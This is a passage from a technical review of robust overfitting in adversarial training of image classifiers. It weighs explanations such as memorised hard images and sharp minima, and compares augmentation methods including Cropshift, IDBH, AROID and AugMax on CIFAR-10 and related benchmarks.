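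The number of unlearnable images is also a poor predictor of how far robust accuracy declines. Wide ResNet-34-10 has less than a third as many such images as ResNet-18, yet its robust accuracy fell further in Yan and colleagues' runs. A larger network may leave fewer images unlearned when its robust accuracy peaks but memorise them more thoroughly afterwards.

### Hard images or small-loss images

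A broader explanation is that robust overfitting comes from all hard images, meaning those with a high loss under attack, whether or not every network misclassifies them. This would help explain why the overfitting worsens as the attack budget grows from 2/255 to 8/255. Over that range, the number of images that all 60 ResNet-18s misclassified rose from 38 to 5,217. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that the overfitting eases at larger budgets. Hard images could still be the cause if the network can no longer fit them at those budgets.

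An earlier experiment by the same lead author seems to contradict this. Yu and colleagues report that removing adversarial examples with a small loss (below 1.5 on CIFAR-10) during training prevented robust overfitting, even though the network already handles these examples best.

At the loss threshold of 1.5, the network gives the correct class a probability of e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so a "small-loss" image may be one that the network has only begun to get right. If training applies the threshold at every step, it also removes each hard image as soon as the network starts to fit it, which would prevent memorisation. The result is therefore compatible with hard images being the cause of the decline. A cleaner experiment would sort the images once, at the peak, and then continue training without the small-loss group in one run and without the high-loss group in another. Removing the responsible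 group should stop the decline.

A transformation that makes images harder to classify should help if small-loss images cause the decline, because it raises their loss. If hard images cause the decline, the same transformation could do harm by creating more of them, unless it also disrupts memorisation. Experiments on the hardness of augmentations therefore partly test these explanations. If a transformation kept the loss on easy images high but did not reduce the decline, that would be evidence against the small-loss explanation.

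### Features that are robust only on the training images

Yu and colleagues explain robust overfitting in terms of features. A feature is robust if its correlation with the label survives any attack within the budget. As training continues, the network comes to fit the training images much better than new ones, and some features become robust on the training set but not on the test set. Yu and colleagues call these non-effective features and argue that robust accuracy falls once these features dominate learning.

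In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the images from that of the perturbations. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed how it handled small-loss examples from epoch 100, before overfitting set in. In one run they removed these examples, and robust overfitting eased considerably. In another they removed only the perturbations and kept training on the clean images, and robust overfitting remained severe, as it did in the unchanged run. They conclude that the images cause the overfitting, not the perturbations.

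That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Removing only the perturbations turns part of adversarial training into ordinary training, which does not train the network to stay robust on those images. Robust test accuracy could fall for this reason alone, so similar declines in two runs may have different causes.

The account is also hard to refute because of how it defines non-effective features. Any network with a large gap between robust training and test accuracy must rely on features that are robust on the training set but not on the test set. Yu and colleagues use the account to explain why two opposite remedies both work, one reducing the weight of small-loss examples and the other raising their loss. Because the account fits both remedies, it cannot predict which one will fail without an independent measure of non-effective features.

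Under this account, random variation would help by making the training images harder to fit, which would keep the network's performance on them closer to its performance on new images. One test is to use an augmentation that keeps the robust losses on training and validation images close together. If robust validation accuracy still fell from its peak, a growing gap between those losses could not be the explanation.

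### Sharp loss surfaces

The loss surface describes how the loss changes with the weights. In a sharp minimum, a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. The loss surface for new images differs slightly from the one for training images, so weights at a sharp minimum on the training surface may have a much higher loss on new images. At a flat minimum, the same difference between the surfaces raises the loss less.

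The evidence comes mainly from methods that flatten the loss surface. Yu and colleagues report that a 2020 method by Wu and colleagues, which adversarially perturbs the weights as well as the images, reduces robust overfitting and improves robustness. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, sharpness-aware minimisation, which also perturbs the weights, prevented the late decline in robustness too, but did not always improve peak robustness.

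Random transformations could favour flat minima because the weights must suit many slightly different versions of each image. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) cites earlier work in which augmentation had this effect, though it weakened as the number of training images grew. Averaging the weights over training may also lead to a flatter region, but another explanation for its benefit is that it combines several models with little extra computation.

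If an augmentation stopped robust overfitting while the loss surface stayed equally sharp, flatness could not be the reason. Testing this requires a measure of sharpness that does not depend on the scale of the weights. In a network whose units output either zero or their input (ReLU units), multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but changing a weight by a given amount now has a different effect.

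### A linear model with noise and an attack

In a linear model with squared loss, we can calculate exactly how much random noise and an attack each contribute to the loss. For example, a model with two inputs and weights w = (3, 4) that misses the target by r = 1 has a clean loss of r² = 1.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each input leaves the average prediction unchanged but makes it fluctuate. The expected loss rises by the variance of that fluctuation:

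r² + σ²‖w‖₂²

The squared ℓ2 norm ‖w‖₂² is 3² + 4² = 25. With σ = 0.1, the loss is 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.25.

An ℓ∞ attacker can move each input by ε in whichever direction increases the error. This adds ε times the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, to the absolute error before squaring:

(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)²

Here ‖w‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7, so with ε = 0.1 the loss is (1 + 0.7)² = 2.89.

If noise ξ comes first and the attacker responds to each noisy input, the expected loss is

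E_ξ[(|r − w·ξ| + ε‖w‖₁)²]

For these numbers it is about 3.15. Noise alone adds 0.25 to the clean loss and the attack alone adds 1.89. Adding both increases to the clean loss would give 3.14, so the combined effect is close to the sum of the two. If the attacker had to choose one perturbation before knowing the noise, the loss would be exactly 3.14.

The two penalties restrain different properties of the weights, as a few other cases with the same σ and ε show:

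| Weights | Error r | Clean loss | With noise | Under attack | Noise, then attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.89 | 3.15 |
| (5, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| (7, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 2.89 | 3.45 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.30 |

Noise harms models with weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) equally, but the attack does less damage to (5, 0), which uses a single input. The attack harms (3, 4) and (7, 0) equally, but noise penalises the single large weight in (7, 0). Training with both therefore discourages large individual weights as well as a large total.

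In the bottom row, where the model fits an example exactly, noise and attack together raise the loss by 1.30, far more than the 0.74 sum of their separate effects. The noise creates an error that the attacker can enlarge, so even a perfectly memorised example keeps pushing the weights down.

With many inputs, noise becomes a weak penalty, for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave in their linear model. For 3,072 equal weights whose squares sum to 1, an error of 1 and ε = σ = 8/255, noise raises the loss from 1 to 1.001, while the attack raises it to about 7.5.

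Crops and masks change many pixels together, so their penalty has a different form. For a random transformation T of one image x with target y, the expected loss is

(y − w·x̄)² + wᵀCw

where x̄ is the average transformed image and C is the covariance matrix of its pixel values. The right-hand term penalises weights along the directions in which the transformation varies the image. A random shift, for instance, mainly changes pixels near edges. The left-hand term shows a cost that zero-mean noise does not have, because the model now fits the average transformed image instead of the original.

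### Which weight norm to penalise

If different penalties restrain different weights, the best penalty should depend on the attack. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) calculated this dependence for binary linear classifiers. They assume Gaussian inputs and labels from a random linear rule, possibly with noise, and let the number of training examples and the input dimension go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The training loss is the worst-case loss plus a penalty λΣ|w_i|^r, where r = 1 gives the ℓ1 penalty and r = 2 the ℓ2 penalty.

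They split the robust error, as Zhang and colleagues did for TRADES, into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that an attack can overturn. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error when examples were scarce and the budget was large. Its advantage came from the second kind of error, whose share vanished under the ℓ1 penalty, but not under the others, as the number of examples per input approached zero.

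With as many training examples as inputs and the best λ for each penalty, the optimal penalty's r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack strength ε increased. At intermediate ε, a penalty with r between 1 and 2 beat both standard penalties. Simulations with 1,000 inputs and ten random seeds agreed with the theoretical curves.

The ℓ1 norm is special here because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, so it measures how far an ℓ∞ attack can move a linear model's output. The same principle applies to attacks that can move some combinations of inputs further than others. Vilucchio and colleagues found that the penalty should then be heaviest on the combinations the attack can move furthest.

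In the linear model, Gaussian noise acts as an ℓ2 penalty. If the theory carried over to deep networks, noise would work best against weak ℓ∞ attacks or with plentiful data, and an ℓ1 penalty would work best against strong attacks with scarce data. Rice and colleagues' experiments give no sign that it carries over so simply. In a single comparison on a ResNet-18, their best checkpoint with an ℓ1 penalty was about two points less robust than their best with an ℓ2 penalty. The theory may also fail to carry over because a pixel's effect on a deep network's output depends on products of weights across layers and on which units are active, so the ℓ1 norm of all the weights no longer measures what the attacker can do. Vilucchio and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work.

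### Generalisation bounds for adversarial training and augmentation

Other theoretical work bounds the gap between training and test loss without solving for the weights. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that fitting noisy labels too closely forces such a gap. For squared loss and predictions between −1 and 1, it satisfies

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ ν − (√R + Lρ)²

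Here ν is the label noise, the part of the loss that no model can avoid on new data, and R is the clean training loss. L is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the prediction can change with the input, and ρ is the Euclidean radius of the attack. An attack can raise the error on a training example by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√R + Lρ)². The robust test loss is at least ν. With ν = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

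Random variation could help here by keeping R from falling so far below the noise level. However, the guarantee no longer holds when Lρ is large. It also concerns label noise, whereas the unlearnable images in CIFAR-10 can have correct labels. The result is therefore a formal counterpart to the memorisation account, but it does not prove that memorisation causes robust overfitting in image networks.

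Stability bounds take a different route, asking how much the trained model would change if one training example were replaced. If the change hardly affects the loss on new data, the model cannot depend much on any single example. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, derived such a bound for stochastic gradient descent. When the adversarial loss is convex in the weights and the step size α is constant and small, one part of it is

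2ε · L_z · α · L · T

T is the number of updates, L bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z bounds how fast the gradient changes with the image. This part arises because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation from one side of the allowed set to the other. The two perturbations can be up to 2ε apart, so the gradients can differ noticeably even when the models are almost identical.

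Doubling either the budget or the number of updates doubles this part of the bound. More training images reduce the rest of the bound but not this part. This is consistent with observations that larger budgets make robust overfitting worse, at least up to a point, and that stopping early helps. Wang and colleagues point out that a 2021 bound by Xing and colleagues did not depend on the budget, while a 2022 bound by Xiao and colleagues did but ignored the data distribution.

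The bound explains less about random transformations, because it contains no term for them and one of their direct effects, noisier gradients, would make it larger. It also covers only a single pass through the training data, whereas robust overfitting usually appears after many passes. Wang and colleagues give a separate bound for non-convex losses, but it also requires the curvature of the loss to change smoothly, a condition that networks with ReLU units do not generally satisfy.

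Bouyahia and colleagues do include augmentation. For m training images and k random transformations, their bound on the expected gap between test loss and augmented training loss has the form

R · [√(2·KL) + √(2·I_data / m) + average of √(2·I_aug / k)]

- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far augmentation moves the data away from the original distribution.
- I_data measures how much information the final weights contain about the particular training images.
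- I_aug measures how much they contain about the particular transformations, given an image.

R here measures how widely the loss can vary. The proof requires the loss to be sub-Gaussian both across augmented data and across transformations of one example. This means that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, which is true of any bounded loss.

Stronger augmentation tends to lower I_data, because the weights depend less on the exact images, but it raises KL and can raise I_aug. Bouyahia and colleagues illustrate this by estimating the mean of Gaussian data with added Gaussian noise. In one dimension, the KL term contributes 0.15R when the noise has half the standard deviation of the data, 0.44R when the two are equal, and 0.90R when the noise has twice the standard deviation. Using more transformations per example reduces the contribution of I_aug but does not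 reduce the shift in the data.

Bouyahia and colleagues state the bound for ordinary training. A bounded adversarial loss would also meet its conditions if the attack came after the transformation, but I_data and I_aug would then depend on adversarial training and be very hard to estimate. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the Gaussian example, the KL term grows with the square root of the dimension. With 3,072 dimensions, a loss between 0 and 1, and noise half as wide as the data, this term alone allows a gap of about 4, although the real gap cannot exceed 1.

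None of these three bounds explains why robust test accuracy rises and then falls. They limit the gap between training and test loss, which can widen even while test performance improves. The two-layer model in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* does learn signal and then memorise noise in separate phases, but only when the network is built to miss one of the signals.

### When extra variation should hurt

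A network that ignored its training images would have I_data = 0 but perform equally badly on training data and new data. Random variation causes this kind of underfitting when it makes the task too hard for the network, as Cutout and MixUp did at their strongest settings in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

Small networks should reach that point sooner because they already fail on more images. In MobileNet-V2, a compact architecture, 8,979 CIFAR-10 training images were robustly unlearnable, nearly six times as many as in Wide ResNet-34-10. A larger perturbation budget should have a similar effect. So should a short training schedule, because each additional kind of variation takes time to learn. An augmentation that helps a wide network at 8/255 may therefore harm a compact one at the same budget.

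Shifted data can be harmful even when the network has ample capacity. A large translation can move the object out of the image, and a 180-degree rotation can make a handwritten 6 look like a 9 while its label stays the same. Bouyahia and colleagues also cite evidence that augmentation can lower accuracy on some classes while raising it on others, which average accuracy would hide.

Measuring robust accuracy on three sets of images can help distinguish these problems: training images with the random transformations, the same images without them, and validation images without them. Low accuracy on all three points to underfitting, which a larger network, longer training or weaker augmentation may reduce. High accuracy on the transformed training images but low accuracy on both untransformed sets points to shifted data. If accuracy is high on both versions of the training images but falling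 on the validation images, the network is still overfitting, and the variation is too weak or of the wrong kind.

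## Choosing random image transformations and their strength

Random variation can reduce overfitting but can also cause underfitting, so its type and strength have to suit the data and the network. Much of the evidence on how to choose them comes from *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023). The paper describes an augmentation by its hardness (how much it lowers robust accuracy on the images it changes) and its diversity (how many different variants it produces). Its results suggest first ruling out transformations that change the label, then calibrating the strength of the rest, then widening their variety, and finally checking that the network can still fit the images.

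### Transformations that keep the label

Whether a transformation is safe depends on the dataset. Mirroring makes many digits invalid, whereas a cat remains recognisable. Li and Spratling flip half of the images horizontally for CIFAR-10 but none for SVHN, which contains house numbers. Their search selected mostly colour changes for CIFAR-10, and mostly rotations and shears (which slant the image) for SVHN.

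Li and Spratling never reduce brightness or contrast below half of the original, to avoid distorting the images too much. The hardness measure cannot distinguish a difficult image from one whose label has become wrong, so it is worth looking at a few dozen images transformed at the highest strength before training on them.

### Calibrating strength with the hardness ratio

A rotation of 15 degrees and a shift of 6 pixels have no common unit, so their strengths cannot be compared directly. Li and Spratling compare their effects on a model that was adversarially trained without any augmentation:

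hardness = robust accuracy on the original test images / robust accuracy on the transformed test images

The model had 46.93% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images under fifty-step PGD. Rotating the images by 15 degrees lowered this to about 30%, which gives a hardness of 46.93/30 ≈ 1.56. A transformation that didn't change robust accuracy would have a hardness of 1.

They calibrated 12 transformations in this way: horizontal and vertical shears, horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, colour saturation, sharpness, brightness, contrast, solarising (which inverts bright pixels), Cutout, and their own cropping method, Cropshift. Ten had seven levels of hardness, at which robust accuracy fell to roughly 45%, 40%, 35%, 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%. Colour saturation and sharpness had only three levels. The table gives the strengths of some transformations at three levels.

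| Transformation | Level 1 (hardness 1.04) | Level 4 (hardness 1.56) | Level 7 (hardness 3.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3° | 15° | 31° |
| Horizontal shift | 1 pixel | 6 pixels | 11 pixels |
| Brightness, relative to original | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Cutout, side of square | 3 pixels | 11 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Cropshift, rows and columns removed | 1 | 9 | 18 |

These strengths apply to one narrow network on CIFAR-10, so another network or dataset needs its own calibration. Calibration requires only one trained model and a series of attacks, which takes much less compute than training a model at every strength. As with choosing checkpoints, validation images are a better choice than the test images Li and Spratling used.

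### Three phases as hardness grows

To isolate the effect of hardness, Li and Spratling trained a separate model for each transformation at each level. They used Wide ResNet-34-1, which is a tenth as wide as the more common Wide ResNet-34-10, and averaged the results over five runs. Each image had a 50% chance of being transformed. Cutout always covered the same place and Cropshift always made the same cut and shift, so that variety would not affect the comparison.

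As hardness increased, the gap between the best and final robust accuracy generally shrank. The accuracies at the end of training went through roughly three phases:

1. Clean and robust accuracy both rose. This happened only with some transformations, such as Cropshift at its two lowest levels.
2. Clean accuracy began to fall while robust accuracy kept rising.
3. Both fell, even though the gap between best and final robust accuracy continued to shrink.

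Li and Spratling attribute the phases to the network's capacity. At first the network can fit the harder images and benefits from them. Later it cannot fit them all, so its clean accuracy falls, but it still gains more from reduced overfitting than it loses. Eventually the loss outweighs the gain.

Stacking several transformations produced the third phase. With only flips and padding-and-cropping, the narrow network finished with 78.96% clean accuracy and 43.84% under AutoAttack. Adding an 8 × 8 Cutout square lowered clean accuracy to 78.41% and raised AutoAttack accuracy to 44.43%, as in the second phase. Combining a 16 × 16 Cutout square with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen operation at a random strength, lowered the two accuracies to 73.37% and 41.92%. The stacked augmentations were also more varied, but variety raised both accuracies in separate tests, so it is unlikely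 to have caused the decline.

Colour changes and shifts did not follow the pattern. At the third level, final robust accuracy with either transformation dropped abruptly to that of a model trained without augmentation. Li and Spratling suggest that the colour change reduces variety, since this setting turns colourful images almost grey. Objects in CIFAR-10 are usually near the centre, so shifting an image mostly replaces background with a black strip, and a larger shift may add little difficulty. The ratio measures how badly a transformation affects a model that has never seen it, not how hard the transformed images remain after the model has trained on them. Calibration is therefore useful for narrowing the range of strengths, but the final choice requires training runs.

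Li and Spratling cite two earlier studies that recommend increasing both the hardness and the diversity of image transformations in ordinary training. Their own results support increasing diversity in adversarial training too, but increasing hardness only up to a limit that depends on the network.

### More variety at the same hardness

Li and Spratling then varied diversity in three ways while keeping hardness about the same.

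In experiments that varied the type of transformation, each image received one transformation drawn from a pool of up to ten, all at the same hardness level. A larger pool reduced robust overfitting and raised final clean and robust accuracy, more so at level 3 than at level 1.

A 4 × 4 square fits into a 32 × 32 image in 841 places, whereas a rotation of a given size has only two variants, clockwise and anticlockwise. The effect of varying the position was tested by comparing Cutout and Cropshift at a fixed position with the usual random versions. Random positions greatly reduced the fall in robust accuracy and improved both final accuracies at almost every level.

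To test the effect of varying the strength, they compared always using level 4 with drawing the level at random from 3 to 5, 2 to 6 or 1 to 7. The average robust accuracy on the transformed images was about 30% in each case. Wider ranges increased clean accuracy for almost every transformation, but clearly increased robust accuracy only for rotation and the fixed-position versions of Cutout and Cropshift.

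The benefit of random positions at equal hardness fits the memorisation account of robust overfitting. A square that always covers the same place leaves most incidental patterns intact for the network to memorise, while a moving square disrupts different ones each time. The small-loss account remains possible, because varied images may also keep the training loss higher, even if they are no harder for the model used in the calibration.

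Variety may matter more when some classes have few images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that when a few classes contain most of the images, most single transformations did not improve robustness, but combinations did. They attribute the improvement to the greater diversity of examples. A combination can change the position, colour and visible parts of a rare class's few images, rather than adding only one kind of variation. However, applying several transformations to an image also makes it harder to classify, so diversity may not be the only reason combinations help.

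### Cropshift, step by step

With the usual 4-pixel border, the hardness of padding-and-cropping varies from one draw to the next, because a crop may remove up to four rows and four columns, or nothing. The rows and columns removed also determine the position of the remaining picture. If the crop removes three columns on the left, the picture moves three pixels left and leaves a black strip on the right.

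Cropshift fixes the total number of rows and columns to remove, and separates the cut from the shift. With a strength of 8 on a 32 × 32 image, one draw could go as follows:

1. Split the total at random, for example into 3 columns and 5 rows.
2. Split the columns between left and right, say 1 and 2, and the rows between top and bottom, say 4 and 1. This leaves a region 29 pixels wide and 27 high.
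3. Place the region at random on a black 32 × 32 canvas. It could start 2 pixels from the left edge and touch the top, leaving 1 black column on the right and 5 black rows at the bottom.

With a 4-pixel border, padding-and-cropping can remove a total of exactly eight rows and columns in only four ways, by shifting the image 4 pixels along both axes. If Cropshift can divide the eight freely among the four sides, it has 3,333 combinations of cut and position. Cropshift can therefore set the strength precisely without giving up variety.

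### The four layers of IDBH

Li and Spratling built Cropshift into a complete augmentation called IDBH, short for "Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness". Each image passes through four random layers. For CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, they are:

1. Flip the image horizontally with a probability of 50%.
2. Apply Cropshift with a probability of 10/11, at a random strength from 1 to 10.
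3. Apply one colour or shape change, such as a different contrast or a rotation of up to 10 degrees.
4. Erase a random rectangle covering 2% to 33% of the image. The weak version does this to half of the images and the strong version to all of them.

They kept the colour and shape changes fairly mild. Making them stronger would add hardness but little variety, whereas a stronger Cropshift adds both. They chose the final augmentation by searching over 80 combinations of settings for Cropshift, erasing and two versions of the colour and shape layer. They ran a separate search for the narrow Wide ResNet, which needed a weaker augmentation with Cropshift strengths of 1 to 5 and no erasing.

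The table shows the results for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, and "best" is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Augmentation | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and padding-and-cropping | 48.21% | 42.46% | 82.50% | 83.99% |
| Cutout, 20 × 20 | 49.18% | 47.75% | 83.35% | 84.14% |
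| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 82.47% | 81.51% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 83.41% | 84.04% |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83% | 48.62% | 81.68% | 82.26% |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34% | 48.94% | 84.98% | 85.82% |
| IDBH, strong | 50.74% | 49.99% | 83.96% | 84.92% |

The baseline, early-stopped training with padding-and-cropping, reached 48.21% robust and 82.50% clean accuracy. The strong version of IDBH raised these by 2.5 and 1.5 points, and even its final checkpoint had 1.8 points higher robust accuracy than the early-stopped baseline. IDBH thus clearly improved on early stopping, unlike Cutout and MixUp in the experiments of Rice and colleagues.

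The comparison favours IDBH in one respect, because Li and Spratling chose checkpoints on the test set and describe no separate validation set for the search over 80 settings, while the baseline had nothing to tune. But they also tuned Cutout and CutMix, and IDBH's lead over the baseline is several times the variation between runs. With the settings found for the smaller network, IDBH also improved Wide ResNet-34-10, raising robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83% and clean accuracy from 85.90% to 88.61%.

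On SVHN, robust accuracy rose from 47.48% to 54.56%, but the baseline there had no augmentation, so this gain is not comparable with the one on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD rose by only 1.1 points, from 20.19% to 21.29%, again with the CIFAR-10 settings.

Cropshift accounts for part of the improvement. When Li and Spratling replaced it with padding-and-cropping in IDBH and retuned the strength, the best robust accuracy fell from 50.74% to 50.15%. That drop is about a quarter of IDBH's lead over the baseline, so the rest must come from the other layers and the balance between them.

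### Why researchers disagreed about AutoAugment

AutoAugment is a collection of colour and shape changes that an automatic search selected for ordinary training. It is usually combined with flips, padding-and-cropping and Cutout. Some early experiments found that it did not improve on early stopping in adversarial training, but Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that it did. On a PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAugment raised final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under hundred-step PGD from 44.86% to 55.18%, compared with 52.67% for the baseline's best checkpoint. They argued that earlier augmentations had not been diverse enough.

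Li and Spratling repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. With AutoAugment, the final checkpoint scored 48.71% and the best checkpoint 49.15%, against 48.21% for the early-stopped baseline. Given the variation between their three runs, the final checkpoint's half-point lead could easily be chance. The best checkpoint's 0.9-point lead is less likely to be chance, but it is still small.

AutoAugment prevented most of the late decline, since the baseline's final AutoAttack accuracy was only 42.46%. But most of its large apparent advantage over early stopping under PGD, which Li and Spratling call a false security, disappeared under the stronger AutoAttack.

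Network size also matters. AutoAugment did better in *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023), which tested it on the much wider Wide ResNet-34-10. The table combines that paper's AutoAttack results with those of the earlier paper, using the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Padding-and-cropping | AutoAugment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-1 | 45.11% | 42.62% | −2.5 |
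| PreAct ResNet-18 | 48.21% | 49.15% | +0.9 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 52.26% | 54.60% | +2.3 |

The same augmentation was too hard for the narrowest network but useful for the widest, as expected from the capacity explanation. The size of the last gain is uncertain, because the earlier paper reported a baseline of 53.42% on that architecture, which would make the gain only 1.2 points.

The training loss may explain another part of the disagreement. Tack and colleagues point out that some of the negative results came from TRADES, while they used plain PGD training. In their own TRADES runs, AutoAugment barely changed the final AutoAttack accuracy, which was 46.03% with it and 46.32% without it. It also made the network much less confident, so they suspect that the images were too hard for this loss. Delaying AutoAugment until epoch 100 raised the accuracy to 48.50%. Li and colleagues also found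 no benefit under TRADES, where accuracy was 48.64% with AutoAugment and 49.10% without it.

The name "AutoAugment" causes some confusion because some experiments may have used only the colour and shape changes, without Cutout or the other parts. A result for AutoAugment is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the exact transformations, network, training loss and attack.

### Learning the augmentation during training

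A search like the one for IDBH has to train a complete robust model for every candidate. Li and colleagues put the search time at 413 hours on an A100 graphics processor for a PreAct ResNet-18. Their method, AROID, learns the augmentation while the robust model trains. A second network, the policy network, takes each training image and outputs probabilities for different flips, crops, colour or shape changes, and erasures. AROID draws one option of each kind and applies them in order.

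Three measures guide the policy network:

- Vulnerability is the increase in the robust model's loss when an attack perturbs the transformed image.
- Affinity is the increase in loss that the transformation alone causes in a fixed model trained without augmentation. Despite its name, a high value means that the image has moved far from the original data.
- Diversity is a penalty on probabilities that are very high or very low, so that the policy network keeps using many transformations.

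AROID looks for transformations with a high value of vulnerability − λ · affinity, where λ sets how strongly it avoids unnatural images. With λ = 0.3, for example, a mild rotation with a vulnerability of 1.2 and an affinity of 1.0 would score 0.9. A severe rotation with a vulnerability of 1.4 and an affinity of 3.0 would score only 0.5, although the attack does more damage to the severely rotated image.

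Because gradients cannot pass through operations such as choosing a rotation, AROID's policy network learns by trial and error. After every five updates of the robust model, AROID draws eight augmentations for the same image, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. This increases the computation of adversarial training by up to about 44%. Drawing four augmentations after every twenty updates reduces the increase to about 10%.

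Li and colleagues compared AROID with IDBH and the baseline under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Network and augmentation | Robust, best | Clean, best |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-10, padding-and-cropping | 52.26% | 85.83% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, IDBH | 55.29% | 88.61% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, AROID | 55.91% | 88.99% |
| ViT-B/4 (transformer), padding-and-cropping | 46.72% | 83.04% |
| ViT-B/4, IDBH | 49.63% | 85.09% |
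| ViT-B/4, AROID | 51.25% | 87.34% |

On the PreAct ResNet-18, AROID was only slightly more robust than IDBH (50.57% against 50.47%). Its main advantage there was its search time of 9.5 hours, but users may still have to tune λ for a new network or dataset.

To measure how much the learned policy contributes, a control experiment drew uniformly from AROID's transformations without a policy network. The PreAct ResNet-18 reached 49.18% robust and 81.00% clean accuracy this way, compared with 48.21% and 82.50% for the baseline and 50.57% and 84.68% for AROID. Random sampling therefore produced about two fifths of AROID's robustness gain but reduced clean accuracy. Learning which transformations to apply produced the rest of the gain and raised clean accuracy above the baseline.

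Without the diversity penalty, the policy network converged on a few transformations and stopped exploring others, and robust accuracy fell to about 22%. Removing the affinity measure lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points, and removing the vulnerability measure lowered it by 0.6. The exact weight of the diversity penalty made little difference as long as the penalty was present.

A saved policy network can also be reused in another training run. On Wide ResNet-34-10, a reused policy reached 55.61%, only 0.3 points less than one learned alongside the model. On CIFAR-100, a policy learned on CIFAR-10 reached 29.67%, compared with 29.75% for one learned on CIFAR-100. Finding a good augmentation policy therefore seems more important than adapting it to each new model.

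### Worst-case mixtures and corrupted images

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) combines randomness and worst-case search in a different way. It builds on AugMix, which sends an image through three parallel chains of one to three random operations and blends the results with the original in random proportions. AugMax also chooses the operations at random, to keep the images diverse, but it uses the loss gradient to find the proportions that make the image hardest to classify.

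AugMax can only change the proportions of the mixture, whereas a PGD attack can change every pixel value independently, so training with AugMax is not adversarial training against small perturbations. The main experiments test models on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a ResNeXt-29 network reached 92.11% accuracy with AugMax and 89.08% with AugMix. These figures are not comparable with accuracies under AutoAttack and cannot be used to predict how AugMax would perform against an attacker with a budget of 8/255.

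A comparison on CIFAR-100 shows that robustness to adversarial attacks differs from robustness to image corruptions. PGD adversarial training did not improve a ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted images, which was 47.71%, compared with 48.46% after ordinary training. AugMix reached 62.67% and AugMax 64.02%.

The same experiment supports limiting hardness while preserving variety, at least for corruptions. When the search could choose both the strengths and the proportions of the operations, accuracy on corrupted images dropped to 38.65%, below that of ordinary training. AugMax also used extra normalisation layers, which rescale features separately for each image. On a Wide ResNet-40-2 with CIFAR-10, these layers raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 89.60% to 90.67%, so the augmentation accounts for only part of its lead.

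AROID's evaluation measures robustness to image corruptions and to adversarial attacks separately, which is necessary for an augmentation intended to improve both. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images without an attack, a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with AROID had 80.61% accuracy, compared with 76.70% for the baseline. When AutoAttack also perturbed the corrupted images, accuracy was 39.72% with AROID and 36.69% for the baseline.

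### Signs that augmentation is too weak or too strong

A large fall from best to final robust accuracy suggests that the augmentation is too weak. With padding-and-cropping, the PreAct ResNet-18 lost 5.7 points under AutoAttack. If robust validation accuracy still falls this much, the next step is to add variety at the current strength, for example with random positions or a larger pool of transformations. If the fall persists and clean accuracy has not dropped, the strength can go up one level.

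An augmentation can be too strong even when the fall in robust accuracy is small. On the narrow Wide ResNet, TrivialAugment reduced the fall from 1.3 points to 0.1, but it also lowered the best robust accuracy from 45.11% to 42.06% and clean accuracy by five points. When peak robust and clean accuracy are both below those of the early-stopped baseline, the augmentation is too hard for the network or the training schedule.

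If robust validation accuracy is still rising when training ends, the network may only need more time rather than weaker augmentation. Li and Spratling trained CutMix for longer than the other augmentations for this reason. If accuracy has levelled off, the augmentation strength should come down, starting with transformations that add hardness but little variety.

If an augmentation raises peak robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, a comparison with a TRADES model of similar clean accuracy shows whether the augmentation is worth using.

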